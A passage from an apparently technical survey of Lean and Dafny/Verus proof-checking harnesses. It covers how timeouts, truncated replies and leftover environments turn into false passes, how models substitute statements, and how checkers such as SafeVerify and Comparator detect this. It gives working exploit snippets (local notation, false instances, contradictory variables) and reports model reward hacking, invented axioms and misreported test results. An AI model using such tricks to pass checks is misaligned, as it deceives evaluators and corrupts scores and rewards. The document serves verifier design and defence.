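Auguste Poiroux had started on a fix some months earlier. It followed the example of LeanDojo, an older toolkit for connecting models to Lean. LeanDojo's REPL sent the proof to the kernel when no goals remained, but it did not work with Lean 4.12.0 or later. Morrison merged Poiroux's fix on 10 April. Within hours Poiroux found that it rejected a large class of valid proofs, and Morrison merged a correction the next day.

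The correction also fixed a variant of the self-citing theorem in which the search tactic `exact?` found the theorem in the environment and used it to prove itself. Tactics now run in an environment that does not yet contain the theorem. Poiroux believed that tactic mode no longer accepted any invalid proofs. He also maintained a copy of the REPL with the fixes adapted to Lean versions as old as a release candidate of 4.7.0, so laboratories whose tools relied on an old version could still get the fixes.

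The new check was too strict for proofs that establish an intermediate fact partway through, as proofs often do. In Lean, this is usually done with the tactic `have`. In tactic mode, a program could send `have : 2 = 2 := by sorry` and then prove the intermediate fact separately. The REPL treated the main proof and the side proof as independent branches. Neither was ever complete, because the main branch still contained the `sorry` and the side branch still contained the main proof's open goal. Kripner showed that even a proof of 1 = 1 with one such step never got the status "Completed".

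Poiroux preferred this to accepting invalid proofs. RexWang, who later re-checked DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs, disagreed, arguing that false rejections could stop a search from exploring a correct path, whereas command mode could still catch false acceptances at the end. His argument is a good one for search, provided that the final check is actually run, because a false acceptance during the search then wastes only some computing time. A false acceptance in the final check produces a false score.

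Kripner and Straka solved the branching problem by checking only the part of the proof term that each tactic adds. If every part has the right type, so does the whole. This method is also faster. If a proof has 100 steps and each adds a part of equal size, re-checking the whole proof after every step means processing 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 parts, compared with 100 if Lean checks each part once. When Kripner first suggested the idea, Poiroux worried that it might let false proofs through again, so in the published system Lean checks every finished proof again without the REPL or the new algorithm.

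Other systems divide the work similarly. The REPL in *Aristotle* checks the types of the terms that tactics produce, to catch errors before the final run. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the Kimina server to guide the search while parts of a proof are still missing, but accepts a result only after a fresh check of the completed file.

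### When no reply arrives

A run can also end before Lean has finished. Lean limits the work it will do, measured in units called heartbeats, and logs an ordinary error when a proof exceeds the limit. The line `set_option maxHeartbeats 0` turns the limit off, and Deming Xu saw the error after commenting out that line in one of DeepSeek's miniF2F files. With the line in place, a slow proof runs until it finishes, the harness's time limit expires or the machine runs out of memory. If the harness or the operating system kills the process, Lean can't write an error message.

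The following invented code shows how a harness could turn this into a pass:

```python
try:
    reply = run_lean(submission, timeout=60)
except Exception:
    reply = {}
errors = [m for m in reply.get("messages", [])
          if m["severity"] == "error"]
proved = len(errors) == 0
```

If the reply has no `messages` field, `reply.get` returns its second argument, an empty list. This is reasonable because the REPL leaves the field out when a proof produces no messages. But the `except` line also creates an empty reply after a timeout or crash, so the code counts no errors and returns "proved".

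LeanInteract lets users avoid this. It raises a `TimeoutError` if Lean takes too long, a `ConnectionAbortedError` if the process closes unexpectedly, a `ChildProcessError` if it isn't running and a `JsonDecodeError` if the reply isn't valid JSON, the text format of the REPL's messages. A caller who handles all four in the same way, as the invented code does, loses the distinction.

The code illustrates a possible fault, not one taken from a bug report, but the interruptions are well documented. OpenAI's *lean gym*, an early REPL for Lean 3, came with a warning that it crashed up to about 0.01% of the time. At that rate, a training round like DeepSeek's, with 8,192 attempts, would average less than one crash. Harmonic's *Running Lean at Scale* describes a service that runs on preemptible machines, which are cheap because the cloud provider can take them back at any time.

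Random crashes of this kind would add only a little noise to the rewards. Timeouts are more dangerous because the submission itself can cause them. If a harness counted timeouts as proofs, any tactic that started a long enough calculation would pass as a proof of any theorem, and training would reinforce that tactic.

Experiments outside theorem proving don't settle how often this happens. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, built faulty checkers for simple Python programs and repaired them one fault at a time. The original checker accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the right return value, not just the right printed text, reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to 0. Ray added a time limit last, when no false passes remained.

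### Incomplete and misplaced replies

A reply can also arrive with a part missing. Visual Studio Code, the usual editor for Lean, shows at most 500 messages for a file. The `apply?` in DeepSeek's miniF2F proof printed about 800 lines of suggestions, and even in versions of Lean that issued the `sorry` warning, the editor did not underline the theorem. Poiroux checked the REPL and found that it returned every message, but a program that kept only the first few hundred would miss the warning too. If the reply breaks off in the middle of the JSON, a careful program gets a decoding error, but one that substitutes an empty reply has the same problem as the invented code.

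Replies could also be matched to the wrong submission. The documented REPL replies do not identify the request they answer, so a program has to match them by order. Suppose a harness stops waiting for submission A after 60 seconds but leaves the process running, and then sends submission B. If A then finishes, the harness reads A's result as B's, and every later reply is off by one. This scenario follows from the message format and is not a reported incident. Killing the process after every timeout prevents this error.

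A process that handles many submissions might also leave declarations from one attempt available to the next. In the REPL, each reply contains an environment number, and a command can start from any earlier environment. A harness can therefore load Mathlib once and start every submission from that same environment, so that ordinary declarations don't carry over from one submission to the next.

The danger comes from using the latest number instead. Suppose submission A contains

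```lean
theorem helper : False := by sorry
```

and the harness rejects it because of the warning. If submission B starts from the environment that A left behind, it can prove anything with `exact helper.elim`. The reply to B is clean, since Lean issued the warning when it added `helper` and does not repeat it for theorems that use `helper`. The model doesn't even have to guess the name, because `exact?` searches the environment for useful theorems. An axiom audit of B's theorem would list `sorryAx`.

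This cross-submission example is also hypothetical, but a similar case, `self_application`, is documented. In that case, the leftover declaration came from the harness's own request to open the proof. The REPL's documentation also warns that scoped notation (symbols with a special meaning in part of a file) may not be restored correctly when another session loads an environment saved to disk. The machines in *Aristotle* don't rely on earlier requests, because each request contains everything needed to reconstruct the proof state.

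### Scoring the same theorem under two rules

The table compares two rules for `mathd_algebra_10`, the percentage problem from miniF2F. The no-error rule counts the theorem as proved unless the harness receives an error, and treats a missing reply as an empty one. The axiom rule requires a complete reply in which `#print axioms mathd_algebra_10` lists only allowed axioms. In the truncated run, the proof is wrong, but the error is in the part of the reply that was lost.

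| Outcome of the run | No-error rule | Axiom rule | Is the proof valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, theorem recorded | Proved | Proved | Yes |
| Error | Not proved | Not proved | No |
| Warning about `sorry` | Proved | Not proved | No |
| Timeout, proof would have failed | Proved | Not proved | No |
| Timeout, proof would have passed | Proved | Not proved | Yes |
| Crash | Proved | Not proved | Unknown |
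| Truncated reply | Proved | Not proved | No |

The no-error rule accepts three invalid proofs: the one with the `sorry` warning, the one that timed out and the one with the truncated reply. It correctly accepts the valid proof that timed out, but only because it accepts every run that returns nothing. It also accepts the crashed run, though there is no evidence that its proof is valid.

The axiom rule accepts none of the invalid proofs, because an interrupted run never prints the axiom list. A harness should still reject runs with errors, since a release candidate of Lean 4.19.0 could print a clean list for a theorem that the kernel had not accepted.

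The axiom rule also rejects valid proofs that run out of time or memory. DeepSeek's correct proof of `mathd_numbertheory_221`, for example, exhausted the memory of some laptops. According to RexWang, it took minutes to check and needed about 17.8 GB. When it failed on Xu's machine, `#print axioms` gave the same "unknown constant" error as for the false `apply?` proof. The correct proof would also fail under the 15-second limit in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, and during training it would earn the same reward as a wrong proof.

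Longer limits would let some of these proofs pass, but they also slow down training. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* reports that increasing the number of Lean processes from 64 to 96 raised the checking speed by less than 1%, which fits its explanation that the slowest proofs determined how long each batch took. Training would slow less if the harness recorded timeouts and crashes as "undetermined" and reran only those submissions, with more time and memory.

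## How can a file that compiles prove a different theorem from the one posed?

How much of the file a model writes largely determines whether it can submit a proof of the wrong theorem, such as the integer version of `mathd_algebra_10`.

### Who writes the statement

In *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of computational and applied mathematics, the harness keeps a template with a marker where the proof belongs. The prompt tells the model to return only the proof, and the harness pastes the model's text in at the marker. That text comes after the statement, so it can't change how Lean reads the statement.

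Many provers need more freedom than a template allows. A proof inside a template can establish intermediate facts with `have`, but a long argument is easier to build from separate lemmas, which a model can prove one at a time and reuse. Lean reads a file from top to bottom, so the lemmas have to come before the theorem that uses them. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model that first proves the target theorem from helper lemmas that still contain `sorry`, then proves the lemmas, splitting the hard ones again. The team says this lets the model explore proofs thousands of lines long.

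Coding agents edit files much as a programmer would. In *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, Patel (2025) posted an Olympiad solution by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code had reordered parts of the problem file and added lemmas. The changes looked natural, but Patel wanted a tool to confirm that the theorem was still the same.

A model that returns the whole file can change the statement or anything above it. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) tests agents in Lean and in Rocq, another proof assistant. It lets the agent edit the file but not its first part, which includes the imports and the statement. It also bars the agent from adding imports, because an imported file can hide redefinitions.

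### Editing the statement

The simplest substitution keeps the theorem's name and changes what follows it. Here is a posed statement with three edited versions, proofs omitted:

```lean
-- posed
theorem target (n : ℕ) (h : 2 ≤ n) : 2 * n ≤ n ^ 2
-- hypothesis added
theorem target (n : ℕ) (h : 2 ≤ n) (h' : n = 2) : 2 * n ≤ n ^ 2
-- bound changed
theorem target (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) : 2 * n ≤ n ^ 2
-- conclusion weakened
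theorem target (n : ℕ) (h : 2 ≤ n) : n ≤ n ^ 2
```

The extra hypothesis leaves a single case to prove, 4 ≤ 4. Changing `≤` to `<` drops the case *n* = 2, which is easy to overlook when reading the file. The weakened conclusion holds for every natural number, so the proof no longer needs `h`. The LongCat team demonstrates a much cruder edit, in which a Putnam problem about sets of integers becomes `True ↔ True` under its original name and `rfl` proves it.

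### Keeping the text and changing its meaning

A harness can check that the theorem's text matches the original character by character and still accept a different theorem, because the meaning of a Lean statement depends on the code above it. In a whole-file submission, the model may have written some of that code. In the discussion of Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), Niels Voss described this as untrusted code that can "bleed into" trusted code.

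New notation is one way to do it. The integer version of `mathd_algebra_10` doesn't require any change to the theorem:

```lean
local notation (priority := 2000) "ℝ" => ℤ
theorem mathd_algebra_10 : abs ((120 : ℝ) / 100 * 30 - 130 / 100 * 20) = 10 := by
  rw [abs_of_nonneg] <;> norm_num
```

The first line makes the symbol ℝ stand for the integers, and the high priority makes Lean prefer this meaning to Mathlib's.

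An instance can do the same to an operation. Symbols such as `∣` ("divides") work for many types of object, and an instance is the entry that tells Lean what the symbol means for one of them. The LongCat team gives a local instance under which every natural number divides every other:

```lean
local instance : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
theorem seven_dvd_ten : 7 ∣ 10 := trivial
```

The team's example problem, `putnam_2025_b3`, concerns a nonempty set *S* of positive integers. Whenever *n* is in *S*, so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The task is to show that *S* contains all positive integers. With the false instance, every positive integer counts as a divisor, so the proof takes a few lines.

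An instance declared in one file can also affect other files. *Vero* (2026), which tests whether agents can build verified software in Lean, describes a new ordering for floating-point numbers declared with priority 2000. Lean's standard instances have a priority of about 1000, so Lean uses the new ordering throughout the repository, even in specifications the agent never touched.

A submission can redefine a name as well. Inside a namespace, which groups related names under a common prefix, Lean prefers local definitions to those in the library:

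```lean
namespace Solution
def Even (_ : ℕ) : Prop := True
theorem target : Even 7 := trivial
```

If the problem comes with its own definitions, the model can edit them. In another of the LongCat team's demonstrations, the problem defines `year` as 2025, and the submission changes it to 15. The difference in the theorem then becomes 15ⁿ − 15ⁿ, which is 0, and every positive integer divides 0.

In the `Even` example, Lean also records the theorem as `Solution.target`, so a harness that looks up `target` won't find it. Rejecting the submission is correct here, but the harness would also reject a valid proof of the correct statement inside the same namespace. A harness that instead searches the text for the statement and accepts it under any name has to run the axiom audit on the theorem it found, since the submission might also contain a different theorem called `target` that would pass the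 audit.

The line `open Real` lets a file write `sqrt` instead of `Real.sqrt`. If a submission replaces it with `open Nat`, the same word means the whole-number square root, rounded down:

```lean
open Nat   -- the posed file has: open Real
theorem root_five : sqrt 5 = 2
```

This is false for real numbers and true for natural numbers.

Lean can also turn an unknown name into a variable, a feature called automatic implicit arguments. Suppose the posed file defines `k` as the integer −1 and the submission leaves the definition out:

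```lean
set_option autoImplicit true
theorem k_nonneg : 0 ≤ k := Nat.zero_le k
```

The posed statement was false, but Lean now infers that `k` is an arbitrary natural number, and the statement is true for every natural number. This feature usually doesn't make a theorem easier to prove, because a theorem about every `k` is normally at least as hard as one about a particular `k`. It helps here only because the type of `k` changed.

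### A false statement with its text intact

Variables are the most direct way to prove a false statement without editing it. Suppose the posed theorem is `theorem target : 2 + 2 = 5` and the submission is:

```lean
variable (h : False)
include h
theorem target : 2 + 2 = 5 := h.elim
```

`variable` declares a hypothesis once for several theorems, so that an author working on, say, a fixed prime number doesn't have to repeat the assumption each time. `include` adds it to the theorems that follow. The third line still contains the posed statement, but `#check target`, which prints the type of a theorem, gives:

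```lean
target (h : False) : 2 + 2 = 5
```

The recorded type, written as a single formula, is `False → 2 + 2 = 5`, which means that if a contradiction holds, then 2 + 2 = 5. The proof term is a function that takes a proof of `False` and returns a proof of the equation. This function has the recorded type, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

Lean is right to accept the recorded theorem, which is true because a contradiction implies anything. Lean's documentation calls this the principle of explosion. But the theorem is useless, because applying it requires a proof of `False`, which nobody can supply. If a later line tries to use `target` by itself as a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, Lean reports a type mismatch. A less conspicuous hypothesis, such as a number *x* with *x* < 3 and *x* > 5, has the same effect as `False`.

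Lean users have done this by accident. In *I accidentally proved 2=3*, Mr Proof (2024) declared `variable (a:2=3)`, used `a` to prove that 2 = 3, and asked how to detect "fallacious proofs". Vincent Beffara replied that the proof wasn't fallacious and simply had the type `2 = 3 → 2 = 3`. Mr Proof didn't need an `include` line because Lean at that time added to the theorem any variable that its proof mentioned. Version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, does the same, but newer versions ignore variables that appear only in the proof unless the file includes them.

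The thread also includes a version that uses an axiom instead of the variable. An axiom audit catches this version but not the original, where the assumption appears only in the theorem's type.

A model can also find a contradiction already present in the formal statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss an example from an early version of CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark. The problem concerns a periodic word whose minimal period *N* is greater than 2ⁿ. The formal version didn't exclude a period of 0, and every word trivially repeats with period 0. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory, and a model could prove any conclusion from them. This was a translation error rather than a substitution, and it has since been corrected.

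### Answers that repeat the question

Some problems ask for a number, a set or a function as well as a proof. The formal version then leaves a definition for the solver to fill in, and nothing in Lean prevents the solver from filling it with the question:

```lean
def answer : Set ℝ := {x | x ^ 2 = 4}
theorem solve : {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = answer := rfl
```

Here the model is allowed to change the definition because the task requires it. The theorem has the right text and meaning, but its proof shows only that the solutions equal themselves.

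*Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2026 AIME. An isosceles triangle *ABC* with *AB* = *BC* has incenter *I*. Triangles *ABC* and *AIC* have whole-number sides, and their perimeters are in the ratio 125 to 6. The task is to find the smallest possible *AB*, which is 245. Lean also accepts the answer `sInf Property`, which means "the smallest number with the required property". To prove that answer, a model has to show only that at least one such triangle exists, such as the one with sides 490, 490 and 20, and doesn't have to find the smallest.

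Sun and colleagues found that general language models and specialized provers both produced many of these empty successes when asked for an answer and a proof. The researchers therefore count a solution only if its answer uses an approved vocabulary, which for this AIME problem means a plain number.

In most evaluations the issue doesn't arise, because the correct answer is already in the statement. Sun and colleagues classify 346 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench as requiring an answer, but the benchmark's Lean leaderboard had 33 results with the answer supplied and only 2 without. In reinforcement learning, *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports that restating the problem's condition as the answer leads to reward hacking, where the model learns to earn the reward without doing the task. Its method accepts a newly proposed answer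 only if all the candidate answers are integers or decimals and the new one is of the same type.

The answer a solver fills in can change the meaning of the statement around it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark that includes open research problems, gives the example `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`. A solver can replace `sorry` with the rational number 1 or the natural number 0, and both equations are true, because the answer's type determines which kind of division Lean uses. The benchmark avoids this by putting the answer in a separate definition with a fixed type.

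### What provers and coding agents have done

The clearest documented case comes from the training of LongCat-Flash-Prover. The reward required the file to compile and the target theorem to keep its definition, but the model could edit everything else. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the pass rate on the training problems rose sharply. The LongCat team found nine patterns in the model's accepted proofs, including contradictory variables, false instances, new notation, redefined concepts, made-up axioms, and `#exit`, a command that makes Lean ignore the rest of the file.

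The team then added a check that compares the structure of the whole file with the original problem, and resumed training from step 80. It tested a model from each branch on the same 1,024 training problems:

| Proofs that pass | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| … and the target theorem is unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| … and the structure check passes | 286 | 499 |

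Under the old reward, the check on the target theorem removed only 4 proofs, and the structure check removed another 713. So the model rarely altered the target, where the harness would catch it, and got its false passes from the unprotected text around the theorem. But the table doesn't separate the nine patterns, so the 713 also include proofs that used axioms and other tricks unrelated to the statement.

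Before the LongCat paper appeared in March 2026, people working with Lean had seen few hacks of this kind. *zero-trust AI benchmark* (Hatfield, 2026) presented a harness that banned 19 words and checked axioms, and others pointed out that it would miss changed statements and redefinitions. One of them, Adomas Baliuka, added in February 2026 that he knew of no language model that used such hacks on benchmarks, but that reinforcement learning might well produce them.

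Patel's figures suggest that coding agents rarely substitute statements when they simply set out to prove a theorem. Patel ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on problems from several benchmarks and counted 371 solutions that compiled without `sorry`. SafeVerify, which compares a submission with the original problem file, rejected 39 of them. Most were rejected for using `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code instead of the kernel, and a few for axioms that Claude Sonnet 4.5 added despite instructions not to. Patel doesn't mention any altered statements.

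The problem may be more common when the model also translates the question. In a mailing list post, *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) warned that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. Jones gave no specific cases, but the essay he linked to, *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, describes one. An early version of Gemini was asked to test a sorting function that contained a deliberate mistake. Gemini rewrote the function correctly, tested its own version and reported that the test had passed.

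In the controlled study *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), models translated English premises into Lean axioms and decided whether a conclusion followed. Models that wrote the translation and the proof together rarely gamed the task, even under conditions designed to provoke gaming. When the experimenters separated the two steps, GPT-5 invented axioms while writing the proof, and comparing the two stages exposed them. DeepSeek-R1 instead mistranslated premises in the first stage, and a language model acting as judge did not detect it.

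### The same problem in program verification

Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus (for Rust) check that code meets a specification of what each function may assume and what it must guarantee. The programmer writes the specification and adds hints such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. If a model supplies the hints, the code and the specification correspond to the posed theorem statement.

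In an example from *DafnyPro* (2026), a model had to add invariants to a loop in which `b` starts at `a + 1`. The correct invariants have to allow for `b` ending up one past the limit `n`. The model instead changed the starting value to `a`, which made the simple invariant `a <= b <= n` sufficient, and Dafny verified this slightly different program.

In Verus, `assume` makes the verifier accept a fact without proof, like an axiom in Lean. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a function that should determine whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The model's "proof" assumes exactly that at the end of the function. The paper calls added assumptions a common pattern of cheating. It checks the model's output for new assumptions and checks that the specification is still compatible with the original. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), a set of instructions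 for agents that write Verus specifications, forbids weakening a specification to hide a defect in the code.

A model that writes its own specification can also make it too weak. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a model to write Dafny programs with specifications and examined 115 of its failures. In 60, the specification was too weak, and the program often verified on its own but fell short of the reference specification. Another 51 had specifications that Dafny could not verify. Only 4 had trivial specifications, and 3 of those used the guarantee `ensures true`, which any program satisfies.

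### Slips and learned behavior

An accidental edit is as likely to make a theorem unprovable as to make it easier. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) uses a second language model to check whether each proof preserves the statement. The example in the checking prompt is a theorem that should be *n* + 0 = *n* but has become *n* + *m* = *n*, which is false unless *m* is 0. No prover can prove it, so a mistake like this lowers the model's score. The mistakes that end up in accepted proofs are the ones that make a theorem easier. A collection of accepted proofs will therefore contain more errors that raise the model's score than errors that lower it, even if no model was ever rewarded for making them.

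The Gemini and Dafny examples fit this explanation. A helpful programmer would ordinarily correct a faulty function, and changing a loop's starting value could be a careless repair. Both changes could also reflect habits from earlier training, but we can't tell from a single output.

LongCat has much better evidence of learning. The two branches shared their first 80 steps and then trained with different rewards. Twenty steps later, the branch with the loophole produced far more false passes and fewer valid proofs. This was only one training run, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Repairing the reward may not have eliminated the problem. The structure check still rejected 203 of the 702 proofs that passed the older checks. We can't tell from the published totals whether these were leftover tricks or harmless changes that a strict check also forbids.

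*Re:Form* also used reinforcement learning, and most of the failures it examined look more like weak attempts than a learned trick. But its own checks had already rejected every case in the sample, so the sample can't show how many weak specifications earned a reward.

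## How can a checker tell that the theorem proved is the one posed?

To compare statements, a checker needs a copy of the posed file that the model can't edit. It can compare only the characters in the file, or also the definitions behind each symbol. A good test case is a "proof" of 2 + 2 = 5 that puts `variable (h : False)` and `include h` above the posed theorem and proves the theorem with `h.elim`. This file compiles and passes an axiom audit.

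### Comparing the text

The algebra benchmark *FATE* (2025) lets models add their own definitions and lemmas, so its harness compares the text piece by piece. It first deletes all comments, which stops a submission from keeping the posed theorem in a comment while proving something else. It then uses search patterns to extract the definitions, instances, lemmas and theorem statements. Every piece of the original problem must reappear word for word and in the same order, and the main theorem must match exactly. If the text passes, Lean checks the file for errors and `sorry`.

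This catches an added hypothesis, a weakened conclusion or an edited definition, but it also rejects harmless rewording, such as `n ≥ 2` in place of `2 ≤ n`. The bigger weakness is that a search for the original pieces doesn't detect additions. The contradictory variable passes because it leaves the theorem's own line intact, and a local instance or a new notation can pass in the same way.

A stricter rule requires the submission to begin with the exact text of the posed file, up to and including the statement. The checker then rejects the example, which adds `variable (h : False)` above the theorem, but it also rejects any submission that adds helper lemmas there. If the required text ends just before the theorem, the model can add lemmas at that point, but it can also add the variable.

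### Pasting the proof under the harness's own statement

In a template like the one in *CAM-Bench*, the harness supplies the theorem statement, so it doesn't need to compare statements. If it pastes only `h.elim` from the example under its own copy of the theorem, Lean reports an error because `h` doesn't exist. The pasted text can still contain `sorry`, so the harness needs the usual checks on the proof.

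The template wrongly rejects valid proofs that depend on separate lemmas. Prado Cunha noticed this limitation in an existing grader while writing a program to grade students' Lean homework (*Checking equality of types between different `Environment`s*, 2024). The grader ignored the student's statement and re-evaluated the proof in a clean environment, where the student's own lemmas were missing.

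A second slot above the theorem would allow submissions to include lemmas, but also to declare a contradictory variable. Wrapping the slot in a `section` would not prevent this. Variables and local notation go out of scope when a section ends, but a submission can close the section itself, declare the variable, and then open a new section for the harness to close, which leaves the variable in scope for the theorem.

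Even a plain template has a small gap on Lean 4.9.0, which adds to a theorem any variable that its proof mentions. If the posed file declares a variable that the theorem's statement doesn't use, a proof can make it an extra hypothesis by mentioning it.

### Comparing the elaborated types

The environment stores each theorem's type as a complete formal term in which the elaborator has resolved the meaning of every symbol. In the contradictory variable example, the reference type is `2 + 2 = 5` and the submission's type is `False → 2 + 2 = 5`. These types differ, so the checker rejects the submission without tracing where the extra hypothesis came from.

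The comparison has to use the terms themselves and not the text that Lean prints for them. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave an example along these lines:

```lean
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

According to Rute, a file in which the plus sign stands for multiplication builds, passes lean4checker and `#print axioms`, and still displays `1 + 0 = 0` under both `#check foo` and `#print foo`. But the theorem's underlying term differs from the reference term because it refers to `instNatAdd` instead of Lean's standard addition.

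Checkers vary in how strictly they compare terms. A syntactic comparison requires the terms to have the same structure. A comparison up to definitional equality also unfolds definitions and computes, so it accepts `n ≥ 2` for `2 ≤ n`, because Lean defines the first as the second. This looser test is safe if both types belong to the same environment, since the kernel would then also accept the submission's proof for the posed statement. But a reference file and a submission produce two environments, and Prado Cunha doubted that Lean's usual definitional equality test could work across them.

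Comparing types also misses changes to definitions. In Prado Cunha's example, the type of the exercise `theorem exercise1 : Foo` is just the name `Foo`, whether the file defines `Foo` as `False` or as `True`. The LongCat team exploits the same weakness in a demonstration that changes `year` from 2025 to 15.

### Comparing the definitions as well

Prado Cunha proposed comparing the two types, then the definitions they mention, then the definitions those mention, and so on. Comparator, a checker from Lean's own developers, does this. Its author, Henrik Böving, explained in the discussion of Rute's *FRO's new verifier* (2025) that it compares all constants in the target theorem's type, along with every constant they use in turn. For `exercise1`, such a check reaches `Foo` and finds `False` in one file and `True` in the other. For the contradictory variable, the types already differ, so there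 is no need to compare definitions.

This strictness sometimes leads to the rejection of a correct proof of an unchanged statement. Leni Aniva's Pantograph includes a check of this kind, which she described in *Track checking function in Pantograph* (Aniva, 2025). Eric Wieser replied with a submission much like this one, which adds an unused definition:

```lean
def bar := {(a, b) : ℕ × ℕ | a * b < 0}
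theorem foo : {(a, b) : ℕ × ℕ | a * b < 0} = ∅ := by simp
```

Lean compiles the pattern `(a, b)` into a small auxiliary definition, names it after the first declaration that needs it, and then reuses it. The theorem therefore refers to `foo._match_1` in the posed file but to `bar._match_1` in the submission, where `bar` comes first. Pantograph rejected Wieser's submission, and Böving said that his own tool and SafeVerify would reject it too.

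Böving thought the two statements were provably equal but not definitionally equal. He advised against clever tricks in a checker that people have to trust, since they tend to cause trouble later. Aniva then got the example accepted by unfolding every definition that didn't appear in both files, which suggests that the statements are definitionally equal after all. As a workaround, Böving later suggested keeping the target statement as a definition in a separate file that the submission doesn't touch.

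Differences between versions also cause false rejections. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a ProofNet problem about perfect sets, which are closed sets with no isolated points. The original benchmark spelled this property out because Mathlib had no name for it at the time, while a later version uses Mathlib's `Perfect`. A mathematician would treat the two as interchangeable, but Lean requires a proof that they are equivalent. A checker that compares terms would reject a proof of one as a proof of the other. The reference and the submission should therefore use the same versions of the benchmark, Lean and Mathlib.

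The table shows how each method handles three substitutions and three valid proofs. The template column is for a harness that pastes in only the proof of the final theorem.

| Submission | Theorem's text | Template | Type | Type and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory variable | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Local instance | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| `Foo` changed from `False` to `True` | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
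| Valid proof with a helper lemma | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Valid proof, `2 ≤ n` written as `n ≥ 2` | Rejects | Usually accepts | Depends on the kind of equality | Depends on the kind of equality |
| Valid proof with the extra definition `bar` | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects if syntactic | Rejects if syntactic |

### Rob Lewis's autograder

Lewis's program, now called *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, marks homework that students upload to the grading website Gradescope. The instructor prepares a reference file, which needs a statement and a point value for each exercise but not a proof. The autograder checks that the student's theorem has the right type, that the proof is complete and that it uses only allowed axioms. The instructor can allow fewer axioms for a particular exercise. In the documentation's example, students have to prove the law of excluded middle without the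 axiom of choice, which Lean's library uses to prove it.

An experimental feature grades definitions by trying to prove that the student's definition equals the instructor's, using a list of tactics that the instructor can set. For example, a student who reverses a list by a different method can get full marks if one of these tactics proves the two functions equal.

In 2024 Prado Cunha criticized the autograder for comparing only the types of theorems, which would let a student redefine `Foo`. The current version uses Comparator to confirm its verdicts.

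Matthew Ballard, who taught a class of 26, doubted that better comparison was worth the effort. He argued that nobody can control an environment supplied by someone else, because a determined cheat can always go further. He planned to look at all the code himself and expected to notice any changes to the test files. Manual review is workable for a class that size but not for the thousands of attempts in a training round.

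### SafeVerify

SafeVerify compares two compiled files. The target file contains the posed theorem with `sorry` as its proof, and the submission file contains the model's work. The check has five steps:

1. The user compiles both files to `.olean` files.
2. SafeVerify replays the declarations from each file through the kernel, as lean4checker does. The later steps use only the replayed environments, so they don't rely on anything the submission did to its original one.
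3. For every declaration in the target, SafeVerify looks for one in the submission with the same name, the same kind (theorem or definition, for example) and the same type.
4. For definitions it also compares the bodies, unless the target's version depends on `sorry`.
5. It lists the axioms behind the submission's theorems and definitions and rejects any beyond the three standard ones.

The contradictory variable fails at step 3 with the message "theorem type mismatch". A commented-out theorem fails at the same step with "declaration not found in submission". Extra lemmas in the submission don't cause a failure, because SafeVerify goes through the target's declarations and looks for each one in the submission.

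Step 4 covers the definitions in the problem file, but SafeVerify accepts whatever the files import without checking it. In the discussion of *A better Lean checker*, Rute asked Mario Carneiro, who wrote the independent Lean checker Lean4Lean, whether he could break SafeVerify. Carneiro thought it looked good but pointed out that a submission could import a second file controlled by the submitter, which SafeVerify wouldn't check. GasStationManager wrote SafeVerify for a website that saves each submission as a single file in a fixed Lean installation. A harness that accepts whole projects has to check the additional files separately.

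Carneiro also thought it would be hard to write a formal specification for SafeVerify that was precise enough to show that a pass implies a proof of the posed theorem. Again, this is because Lean isn't good at handling two environments when neither extends the other. No participant produced a false proof that got past the comparison in a single file, but that is weaker evidence than a specification would provide.

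### verify_proof

Axiom Math's *verify_proof* is an online service that takes the posed statement and the submission as text. Every declaration in the posed statement must appear in the submission with the same kind and type, and ordinary definitions must also have the same value. By default, the service compares types up to definitional equality. Users can turn this off, which makes the check faster but, according to the documentation, "may very rarely reject valid proofs".

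The service also replaces the submission's imports with its own by default. This makes it faster, since it can keep Mathlib loaded, and blocks the trick Carneiro described, in which a submission imports a prepared file.

Unlike SafeVerify, `verify_proof` doesn't replay the submission through the kernel. *AXLE* (2026), which describes the platform behind the service, says that for scalability the tool assumes every declaration entered the environment through Lean's normal, kernel-checked route. A submission can break that assumption by running code that adds an unchecked declaration, as Limperg did with `falso`. Axiom Math calls this a known limitation that it doesn't expect to fix and recommends additional checkers for untrusted code. So `verify_proof` compares statements thoroughly, but a pass from it is weaker evidence that the proof is valid than a pass from SafeVerify.

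### LeanParanoia

Oliver Dressler's LeanParanoia works without a reference file. The user names a theorem, and the tool checks for warning signs such as nonstandard axioms, `sorry`, unfilled metavariables and native computation. It also replays the environment with lean4checker and searches the source text for a configurable list of forbidden phrases, including `local instance` and `local notation`.

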